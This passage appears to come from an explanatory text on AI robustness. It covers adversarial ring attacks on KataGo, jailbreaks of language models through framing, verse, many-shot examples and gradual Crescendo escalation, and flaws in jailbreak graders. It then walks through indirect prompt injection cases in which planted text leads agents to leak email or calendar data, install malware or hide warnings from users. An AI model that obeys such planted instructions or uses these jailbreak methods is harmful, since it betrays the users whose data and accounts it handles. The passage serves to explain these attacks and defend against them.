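Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert Go player, learned the attack by studying records of the adversary's games, then used it without help from a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program run by someone else, which was the strongest program on a popular Go server at the time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move.

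Pelrine won after giving the KataGo-based program a nine-stone advantage, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. Shin, by comparison, needed a two-stone advantage to win by ordinary play. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, whose developers have not released its code, so KataGo in effect served as a surrogate model for FineArt.

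### Training against the ring

In December 2022 KataGo's creator, David Wu, began adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it. He collected positions from the attack and added variations by hand, and 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from these positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network when the new network used search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks. It won 47% of games against them at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. Its win rate against the old, undefended network fell from 97.3% to about 56%, so the extra training had partly replaced one specialised attack with another.

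Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. The first was to repeat the contest between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The second was to train a new Go program with a different kind of neural network. The table shows how new attacks fared. The last column compares the adversary's training compute with the target's. The adversary's figure includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it was built from.

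| Target | Visits per move | Attack | Won by the adversary | Compute compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring, new adversary | 81% | 5% |
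| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring, ninth-round adversary | 42% | 26% |
| Program with a different network | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo had trained on positions from both attacks on its predecessor, but a third ring attack still beat it. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also includes a game in which Pelrine himself beat the December 2023 network, which was playing without search.

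KataGo learned to beat each adversary it trained against in the nine rounds, though rarely in every game. The new adversary in the table had not trained against the intermediate versions, yet it beat the final version at 512 visits. It won only 4% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits, so the defence had some effect. The defence may also have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat the final version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

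Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Defending against a known attack therefore takes fairly little computing, but the defender has to prepare for every variation because an attacker needs only one that still works.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu first suggested that the network fails to track where a ring begins. As information passes around the ring, the network may count the same liberties repeatedly, as someone walking around a lake in fog might count the same benches twice. This would make the group look much safer than it was. Wang and colleagues found some support for a problem specific to rings. When they broke a ring by changing a single stone, a few parts of one late layer responded very differently, although the change hardly affected the state of the game.

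KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, so it might be especially prone to this mistake. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached top human level with 32,768 visits per move, but it also lost to ring attacks. Even the original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits.

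This counts strongly against the idea that convolution is the cause, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause. A KataGo developer gave a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work. Rings are rare in self-play, but there are a huge number of kinds, which differ in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside, the number of liberties on each side and so on. Ten such properties with two possibilities each would make 1,024 kinds. An adversary that finds one kind KataGo misjudges has little reason to look for others, so training on its games leaves most kinds unexplored.

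The same developer had a different explanation for the "gift" attack, in which KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing. KataGo's natural reply would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. This rule rarely affects the right move, and the developer found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the rule changed. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a mistake about a ring.

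Both research teams suggested training a program against varied opponents instead of a single copy of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such methods in the fighting game *Street Fighter*. The methods made the trained players harder to exploit, but a program trained specifically to beat them still won more than half its games against each one. People could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment. It is uncertain how well these methods would work in Go, where a much stronger player might learn more from varied opponents.

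### From Go to language models

Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should favour defenders, because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a player can be harder to exploit without being worse in ordinary games. Even so, none of the defences made KataGo as reliable as an amateur, who can beat the ring attack almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring first. Superhuman average performance is therefore not enough to prevent elementary mistakes. Ability still has some bearing on robustness, since more search consistently made KataGo harder to beat.

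Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder in more open-ended settings. That is plausible for language models, because users can type anything. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and KataGo's reliance on self-play is one possible reason. Language models first learn from text written by a great many people, which probably covers many situations that a model talking only to itself would never produce.

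The attackers also had advantages that someone attacking a commercial chatbot may lack. They played about a million games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the rules determined exactly who won each one. A chatbot's developer can block suspicious users or update the model, and judging whether an answer is really harmful is often harder than determining who lost a game of Go.

The ring attack resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described in language models, where training covers too few of the situations an attacker can create. Their other explanation for jailbreaks, a conflict between a model's objectives, does not apply to KataGo, which is trained only to win. A method that makes Go programs robust might therefore leave language models vulnerable to attacks that exploit such a conflict.

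## Jailbreaks through wording and conversation

Many jailbreaks consist of ordinary sentences that anyone could write. They work because a model's response depends not only on what the user wants but also on the purpose the user gives, the style of the language, the text that came before, and how suddenly the harmful subject comes up. An attacker can change any of these while keeping the same goal. Such jailbreaks can exploit conflicting aims and gaps in safety training, the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed.

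### Changing the frame

Attackers can give a forbidden request an acceptable setting, such as a story, a role or a professional purpose. The pupil who asked the homework assistant for a play with an essay in it used fiction. Another pupil might claim to be a teacher who needs a finished essay to show the class. The assistant can't check this claim, and refusing every time would make it less useful to real teachers, who make the same request for good reasons.

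Developers face the same problem with more serious requests. The Indian Express reports that researchers at the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by telling it they were testing the network's defences. Refusing such requests might stop criminals, but could also stop companies from testing their own systems.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested frames on three recent Anthropic models. An open-weight attacking model rewrote each of 7,826 harmful requests once, using persuasion strategies such as appeals to authority, without feedback from the target. Franco compared this with fixed templates, which treat every request the same way, and with two search methods that rewrite a request based on the target's responses. Five other models then judged the apparent successes, and an attempt counted as a success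 only if at least four of them rated the response harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion, one rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial test) | not tested |
| Rewriting with several branches | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

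Persuasion hardly ever worked on Fable 5, but it worked almost as often as the best search method on its successor, Fable 5.1. Updating a model can apparently weaken its resistance to one kind of jailbreak. The size of the change is uncertain because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1.

Fable 5 also did well partly because it left many attempts unanswered. It answered only 56.1% of the persuasion and branching-search attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, the branching search succeeded about equally often on the two models (9.7% and 10.1%). Persuasion still worked much less often on Fable 5 (0.7%, compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8), so unanswered attempts do not explain that difference.

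The templates included a well-known role-play script and a request for an encyclopaedia article. Together, the six succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8. Even if one template had produced all 80 successes, it would have worked on only about 1% of requests. This may be because developers can train a model against a script once it circulates, whereas a frame invented for one request is new each time.

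### Changing the form

An attacker can also rewrite a request in an encoding, a rare language or an unusual style that safety training may not have covered. In 2023, Wei and colleagues often jailbroke GPT-4 and Claude with a standard encoding. Franco's templates, which included an encoding and ciphers, failed almost completely on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. This suggests that training has largely closed the gap in these models.

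The effect of verse is less obvious because the request stays in readable language. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 poems in English and Italian that expressed harmful requests through metaphor and ended with a clear instruction. They printed a harmless stand-in, six lines about a baker's oven that end by asking how to make a layered cake.

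Researchers sent each of 20 jailbreak poems once to 25 models from nine developers. On average, 62% of the poems succeeded. The rate ranged from 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero on GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. The paper gives no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so it is unclear how much the verse contributed. It also calls the poems its "Top 20", so they may have been the best of a larger set.

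A second experiment did include a prose baseline. DeepSeek-R1 turned 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse, following fixed instructions and using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The average attack success rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. The table shows averages for six of the nine developers and for all 25 models.

| Developer | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in machine-written verse | 20 hand-written poems |
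|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 92% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 88% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

The comparison is good evidence that rewriting requests as verse weakened most of these models' refusals. But "universal" is too strong, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe responses less often to verse (0.60%) than to prose (2.27%).

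Three open-weight models judged the responses, and a response counted as unsafe if at least two labeled it unsafe. People checked a sample of 600 responses and mostly agreed with the models. Compliant engagement with a harmful request counted as unsafe, as did actual instructions, so a willing but vague reply could count as a successful attack. All three judges were also among the 25 models attacked. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a probable lower bound because they judged conservatively, but they acknowledge that model judges tend to label too many replies unsafe. The increase from prose to verse is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

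Press accounts give a different number of models; the Indian Express, for example, says the researchers used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems. That figure probably comes from the same group's later *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which covered 31 models. Its five ways of rewriting requests did not include verse. They changed the apparent purpose of a request as well as its form, by disguising it as a scholarly or literary task such as settling a theological debate or interpreting a memoir.

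The success rate in that benchmark was 3.84% for plain requests and about 55% for the rewritten ones. Among newer models, it ranged from 9.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The grading was lenient toward the attacks, because the judges saw only the response, without the request, and had instructions to classify doubtful cases as unsafe. This alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between plain and rewritten requests, but it may have widened the gap, since a long interpretation of a sinister text gives a judge more to doubt.

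Why verse works is still unclear. A model has to understand a request to answer it usefully, so it is unlikely that models just miss the harmful purpose behind the metaphors. Some evidence suggests that understanding makes a model more vulnerable. The machine-written verse succeeded on 1.5% of requests to GPT-5 nano, 3.7% to GPT-5 mini and 6.1% to GPT-5, perhaps because the smaller models could not work out what the poems were asking for. Bisconti and colleagues also suggest that small models may refuse anything odd.

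Models seem to notice poetic form itself. *Ar dzejoli var apiet MI drošības noteikumus. Ko tas mums īsti pasaka?* (Taranda, 2026), a Latvian opinion column, reports that a model in the group's follow-up work could accurately tell verse from prose. The original experiments changed metre, imagery and narrative together, so they can't show which matters. Researchers could find out by testing rhymed requests without metaphor and metaphorical requests in plain prose.

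### Filling the context with examples

A language model tends to continue patterns in the text it is given. Suppose a pupil asks for an essay after pasting in a long invented transcript in which an assistant writes one finished essay after another. The transcript makes another essay a more natural continuation than a refusal.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic reported that prompts containing up to hundreds of invented exchanges could overcome the refusals of leading models of the time. They called this many-shot jailbreaking. It had become practical because developers had greatly increased the amount of text a model could read at once. The effect followed a power law like the one Hughes and colleagues later fitted to repeated tries, with the number of examples in place of the number of tries:

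−ln(probability of a harmful answer) = a·n^(−b)

With invented constants of a = 8 and b = 0.5, the probability is about 0.03% with one example, 14% with 16, and 61% with 256. This illustrates how a method that looks harmless in a short test can become effective in a long prompt.

One of Franco's six templates used a few examples of this kind. Even if it had produced every success from the six templates, it would have worked on about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5. This result is reassuring about short prompts, but it is weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of examples.

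### Moving one step at a time

The attacks described so far fit into a single message, but an attacker can also use a longer conversation, starting with a harmless request and moving gradually towards the goal. A pupil might ask the homework assistant what caused the English Reformation, then ask for a list of the main arguments, then for a few sentences on the first one, and continue until the assistant has written the whole essay. Each request goes only slightly further than the one before, so the assistant has no obvious point at which to refuse.

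In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described an attack they called Crescendo, in which each new message refers to the model's previous reply and asks for a little more. They reported high success rates on every system they tried in 2024, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot, and built a program to automate the attack. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) attributes the effect to models' tendency to follow patterns and to give extra weight to recent text, especially their own. On this account, Crescendo resembles many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model supplies the examples of compliance.

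A defence that works against single messages may fail in conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a test of a model that developers had trained to resist harmful requests. In earlier research, various single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average against this kind of training. In the 2025 test, automated Crescendo attacks of up to ten turns succeeded 54.2% of the time. The two figures come from different studies, and the 2025 figure relies on another model's judgments, which were sometimes wrong. The researchers therefore also carried out five attacks by hand, which confirmed that the method worked but did not establish how often.

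In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation on 15 commercial models. They work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has an interest in showing that models need protection. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
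| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

An attack counted as successful if Cisco's own evaluation process had recorded that the attacker achieved the objective. Conley and Chang used these yes-or-no records without judging the responses again, and they warn against treating the success rates as the true rate of harm. They also tested the models without the filters and other safeguards that a finished product might have.

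The conversation rates are shares of attacks, and conversations contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If every conversation had contained that number, the 11.16% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 could mean that between 11% and 54% of conversations included a success. The share would be 11% if every attack in those conversations succeeded, and 54% if no conversation had more than one success.

All three of Amazon's Nova models in the test did much better in conversations than against single messages, although extra turns should only give an attacker more chances. The length of the conversation therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two columns. The two tests probably differed in other ways, such as how hard the attacks were. It is safer to conclude that a model's score on single messages is a poor guide to its score in conversations.

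Across all 15 models, role-play attacks succeeded 29.89% of the time, compared with 20.04% for Crescendo attacks, which escalate gradually. An attacker can combine the two by keeping up a role over several turns. A related tactic is to split a task into parts that each look innocent. This exploits the model's failure to connect the parts and doesn't need steady pressure within a single conversation.

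### Useless answers

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. It may misread an encoded request, reply to a poem with vague imagery, or put so much effort into following complicated instructions that it makes mistakes in the answer.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) found that jailbreaks that overcame refusals tended to make the models less capable. Some jailbreaks even made it harder to get harmful answers from an "uncensored" open model. Such a model has few refusals to overcome, so the jailbreak could do little except make its answers worse.

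Jailbreaks can make a model less capable, which gives some protection against misuse, but this protection seems to be fading as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, so a model that usually gets 60% of the questions right would fall to about 40%. Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost only 7.7%.

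Most of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, and larger models can read ciphers that smaller ones cannot, which explains part of the difference. The researchers also asked each question in ten ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a persistent attacker might. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make their best models much less capable.

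That conclusion seems sound for answering questions, but multiple-choice tests don't show whether a jailbroken model can carry out a long task without errors. The average loss was larger on the test that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on the one that relied mostly on recall (12.0%). In a preliminary experiment with some of the jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on an agentic task.

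### Graders that count too much

A grader that only checks for refusals will overstate how often jailbreaks succeed, because a model can comply and still give a useless answer. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, gives vague or wrong answers to 30 and gives useful answers to 10. Counting every non-refusal as a success gives a success rate of 40%, but counting only the useful answers gives 10%.

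Souly and colleagues found that the automated graders in use in 2024 greatly overstated jailbreak success compared with human judges, mainly by giving poor answers too much credit. They also noted in an early version of the paper that some test questions were too vague to require a harmful answer, some were impossible for a language model to answer, and models answered others even without a jailbreak.

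The StrongREJECT grader uses a language model to judge whether a response refuses and to rate how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. Suppose refusals score zero and other responses score the average of their two ratings, rescaled to 0–1. A moderately convincing answer with no specific information, rated 3 and 1, would then score 0.25, whereas a grader that looked only for refusals would count it as a complete success.

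StrongREJECT has weaknesses of its own. The grading instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tell the model to choose the higher rating when in doubt. An answer can also be convincing and specific but wrong, which only someone who knows the subject would notice. Even so, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports that StrongREJECT was among the best of six graders at matching human judgments. All six used the same underlying model, so the differences came from how they used it. The two best graders split the judgment into parts, and those that asked for a single overall verdict generally did worse.

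A grader that looks for refusals can also miss successful attacks. The homework assistant might say it can't write the pupil's essay, then provide a complete "example" on the same subject. When Franco read a sample of confirmed successes, about a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of these went on to supply the harmful material.

Conversations give a lenient grader more chances to make a mistake. In the automated tests in *PsychoPass* (2026), a model scores each reply from 0 to 1, and the attack counts as a success as soon as a reply scores at least 0.8 within eight turns. If a grader wrongly gave 5% of harmless replies a score that high, and its errors were independent, it would record a false success in 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%, of conversations with eight harmless replies. Grading errors could therefore explain part of the gap in success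 rates between single messages and conversations, unless someone rechecks the successes.

Franco had five judges recheck the responses that a faster grader had flagged as harmful. In the repeated-rewriting attack on Opus 4.8, the judges confirmed only 15.5% of the flagged responses. The judges' ratings also varied widely. Across all the attacks, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of the flagged responses harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20.0% harmful.

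The number of judges' votes required to count an attack as successful can change which model looks safer. With one vote out of five required, persuasion and branching search together succeeded slightly more often on Opus 4.8 (10.39%) than on Fable 5.1 (9.91%). With all five required, the rates were 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1.

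## Instructions hidden in what a model reads

An attacker can carry out prompt injection without ever using the target model. They place instructions where a model is likely to read them, such as in a review, web page or email, and wait for someone else to give the model a task that leads it there.

### The restaurant review, step by step

The diner from the earlier example now asks the assistant which nearby restaurant has the best reviews. The token sequence starts with the developer's instructions, followed by the diner's question. The model cannot answer from memory, so it writes a request to a search tool. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the reviews to the end of the same sequence, and the model then writes its answer after them.

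One of the reviews contains the sentence the restaurant owner planted, so the sequence holds two requests, the diner's and the owner's. Both affect the probabilities of what comes next. If the owner's sentence raises the probability of his restaurant's name enough, the answer starts with that name.

The attack could do more harm than a poor dinner if the diner has also given the assistant access to email so that it can book tables. The model sends an email by writing text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises and acts on, so planted text that changes what the model writes can also change what it does. The owner could plant a request for the diner's bookings at rival restaurants, and the assistant could find them in the diner's private email and send them out.

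An assistant that can edit files faces another risk. A sentence planted in a review could make it save a note that the restaurant is the diner's favourite. The assistant might read that note a month later and recommend the restaurant again, even if the website had since deleted the review.

### Worms and pirates in 2023

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and called it indirect prompt injection. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues argued that a model reading an untrusted page is much like a computer running untrusted code.

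Researchers built a chat application on GPT-4 with mock tools for reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. In one test, an email with planted instructions got the assistant to forward them to the user's contacts, whose own assistants could then pass them on, like a computer worm. In another, planted instructions made the assistant talk like a pirate and copy part of the attack into its notes. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to consult those notes, when it started talking like a pirate again.

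Greshake and colleagues also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, using invisible text on a web page. The text instructed the chatbot to learn the user's real name without arousing suspicion, but suggested no tactics. In one session, a researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather. The chatbot asked about the researcher's plans for the next day, then about their work, and then whether they wrote under their real name.

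These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. The mock tools returned only prepared content. Planted comments aimed at the coding assistant GitHub Copilot worked in small examples but much less well in larger programs.

Some of the mock attacks later worked on a real assistant. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, the security company Radware found that hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT leak data from a connected mailbox, save instructions in its memory or spread the text to other people. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025 but did not explain how.

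### Why labels don't keep the sources apart

Developers try to separate the diner's words from the owner's. They put special tokens around each piece of text to label its role, such as "user" for the diner's question and "tool" for search results. They then train the model to follow requests labelled "user" and to treat text labelled "tool" only as information.

But the labels are also tokens in the sequence. Nothing in the network prevents a sentence labelled "tool" from acting as a request, so the model has to learn to follow the labels, as it learns to refuse. In ordinary conversations the label almost always matches the style of the text, because users ask for things and search results look like web pages. A model can therefore learn to judge the source of text partly by its style, and an attacker can exploit this by writing a web page that sounds like a user.

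In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested which clue matters more when the two disagree. They took passages of ordinary web text, put each one inside the labels for five roles, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Each passage had the same wording in every role, so the probe could learn only from the labels' effect on that activity.

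The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the average probability it gave that the model's own reasoning was reasoning was 85%. This average was 83% when they removed every label and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation "user". In the latter case, the probe gave only a 2% probability that the reasoning was user text. In a wider test, they labelled text that sounded like a user as tool output, and the probe gave it only about a 9–20% probability of being tool output, depending on the model.

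The same measurement predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model's activity showed the least confusion about roles to 70% where it showed the most.

That correlation could have another cause, since the planted text that sounds most like a user may also be the clearest request. Ye and colleagues have stronger evidence from their own attack, in which the planted text imitates a role the model trusts. When they had another model remove the imitated style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%), so the argument itself hardly mattered.

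Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist" in the model's internal representations. This seems too strong, since the labels did shift the probe's reading a little. Most of the models they attacked, all made by OpenAI, also resisted standard injections, which succeeded 0–2% of the time on all but one model, where the rate was 26%. Ye and colleagues suspect that models have memorised what common attacks look like rather than recognising where text comes from. Their own new attack succeeded 56–70% of the time in the same test. We would expect this if models had memorised common attacks, although a model with a weak sense of the source might produce similar results.

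Even a model that read labels perfectly would be vulnerable if an attacker could get text into the user's own message. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw of roughly this kind. Researchers at the security company Varonis found that a specially made link could run a prompt in Copilot without the user's consent and leak the user's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026.

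### Two public competitions

In spring 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs contests where people attack AI systems, held a month-long competition with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and handling medical records, and participants did not know which model they were attacking.

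More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model broke its rules repeatedly in every setting. Many of the successful attempts reused the same idea, so the number of distinct weaknesses must be much smaller. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), counted each successful attempt as a vulnerability when writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that the exercise had identified 62,000 vulnerabilities.

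Participants could attack as the user or plant instructions in material the agent would read. The table shows the share of sessions in which each approach succeeded. These rates are not comparable with the 3.4%, which is a share of attempts.

| What the agent did | Attack by the user | Planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a forbidden goal | 7.0% | no figure |
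| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Planted instructions worked nearly five times as often overall and almost nine times as often for prohibited actions. Participants chose their own methods, so they may have planted instructions mainly where that looked easy. Still, the gap is so large that I expect a controlled comparison would show some of it.

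The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition, to measure how well attacks transfer between models. The models broke their rules in 20–60% of settings when given one attack per setting, and most did so in nearly all settings when given ten. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones as well, and models from the same developer tended to fail against the same attacks. One attack text, reused with only the harmful task changed, worked in 58% of settings on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

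A second competition tested only planted instructions and required that the user not notice the attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent email. Text planted in a marketing message gets the assistant to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

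In this competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. But they could not adapt to the agent's replies within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

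Attacks again transferred more easily in one direction than the other. The organisers reran the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks selected from successes against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions.

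Differences between scenarios may also help explain the result. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and those may have been the ones where any model is easiest to attack. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would show how much of the difference comes from the attacks.

### Misleading a model without giving it an order

The restaurant owner could also leave out the instruction and post ten glowing reviews under false names. The assistant might still rank his restaurant first. Perfectly separating instructions from data wouldn't help, because reviews are supposed to influence the ranking, and any material a model uses can mislead it.

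In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a much less visible way to do this to coding assistants. When a programmer asks for a new function, the assistant automatically collects other code from the project and adds it to the model's input. All seven major assistants the researchers examined collected code this way, and none let the programmer view, limit or log what it had collected.

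The attacker in the study is a contributor to the project who renames variables or functions in the shared code. The program works exactly as before, but the new names change the model's input, and the model may then write faulty code for someone else. This attack resembles an adversarial example, except that the attacker changes names instead of the pixels in an image.

To find harmful names, a program can try many and watch how confident the model is in its output. Štorek and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the n tokens the model writes:

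(1/n)·Σ ln p_t

Here p_t is the probability of token t, given everything before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the average log probability is about −0.14. If a new name lowers the first two to 0.7 and 0.6, the average falls to about −0.32. Less confident answers are more often wrong. Štorek and colleagues found that combining two changes that each lower confidence tends to lower it further, so the program can build up a harmful combination one change at a time.

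They tested eight models on short Python tasks, adding three unrelated solved problems to the input as the collected code. They counted only tasks that a model had solved correctly before the attack. On average, the attack caused bugs in 83.67% of these. In a separate test, it led models to write working code with a security flaw in 52.26% of cases. For GPT-4.1, the bug rates on two sets of tasks were 81.82% and 40.69%, and the security flaw rate was 50%.

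These are worst-case figures, because the program kept trying new names until one worked or it ran out of queries. They don't mean that an innocent renaming would break most answers. Introducing bugs took an average of 20 to 501 queries, depending on the model and the tasks, and introducing security flaws took thousands. Using the model's confidence to guide the search raised the success rate for bugs by at most 8.79 percentage points over trying names without guidance, which suggests that harmful names are fairly common.

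The faults can be hard to spot. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a function that failed only on lists with a single element. In the security cases that Štorek and colleagues examined closely, the model had left out a safety check, so a reviewer would have to notice that the check was missing.

Štorek and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot. Copilot had written a safe database search, but after they renamed one variable, it repeatedly wrote a version open to SQL injection. They reported the problem to GitHub, which appears to have fixed that case. An attacker would still need permission to change the project's code and a good idea of what the assistant will collect. The researchers also acknowledge that names found in one context may not work in another.

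### A calendar invitation and a planted file

In January 2026, researchers at the security company Miggo disclosed a way to read someone's private calendar through Google's assistant, Gemini. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, which led it to read the invitation.

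Gemini then summarised the victim's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. The attacker needed no access to the victim's account, because Gemini already had permission to read the meetings and create events. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

Miggo's attack was a demonstration by researchers, but another security company, Forever Security, says it found a real attempt on a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the attacker disguised a file of instructions for coding agents as engineering notes. The instructions directed an agent to install malware and send out session tokens, which can give an attacker access to the user's accounts. Forever Security says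 it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company could not establish how the file got onto the computer, but suspects a compromised website placed it in the downloads folder.

The company reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It argues that neither developer has a bug to patch, because both design their agents to follow this kind of instruction file. The feature itself may not be a bug, but developers still decide which folders an agent should trust.

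Planted instructions can also come from a business the agent is dealing with. As part of its measures against abuse, Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company says it will stop the practice.

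## Why the model often does not recognise manipulation

"Recognising" an attack can mean several things, and a model can do one of them without the others. A model that follows a jailbreak or a planted instruction may therefore have recognised the attack in some sense, even though it usually gives no sign that anything is wrong.

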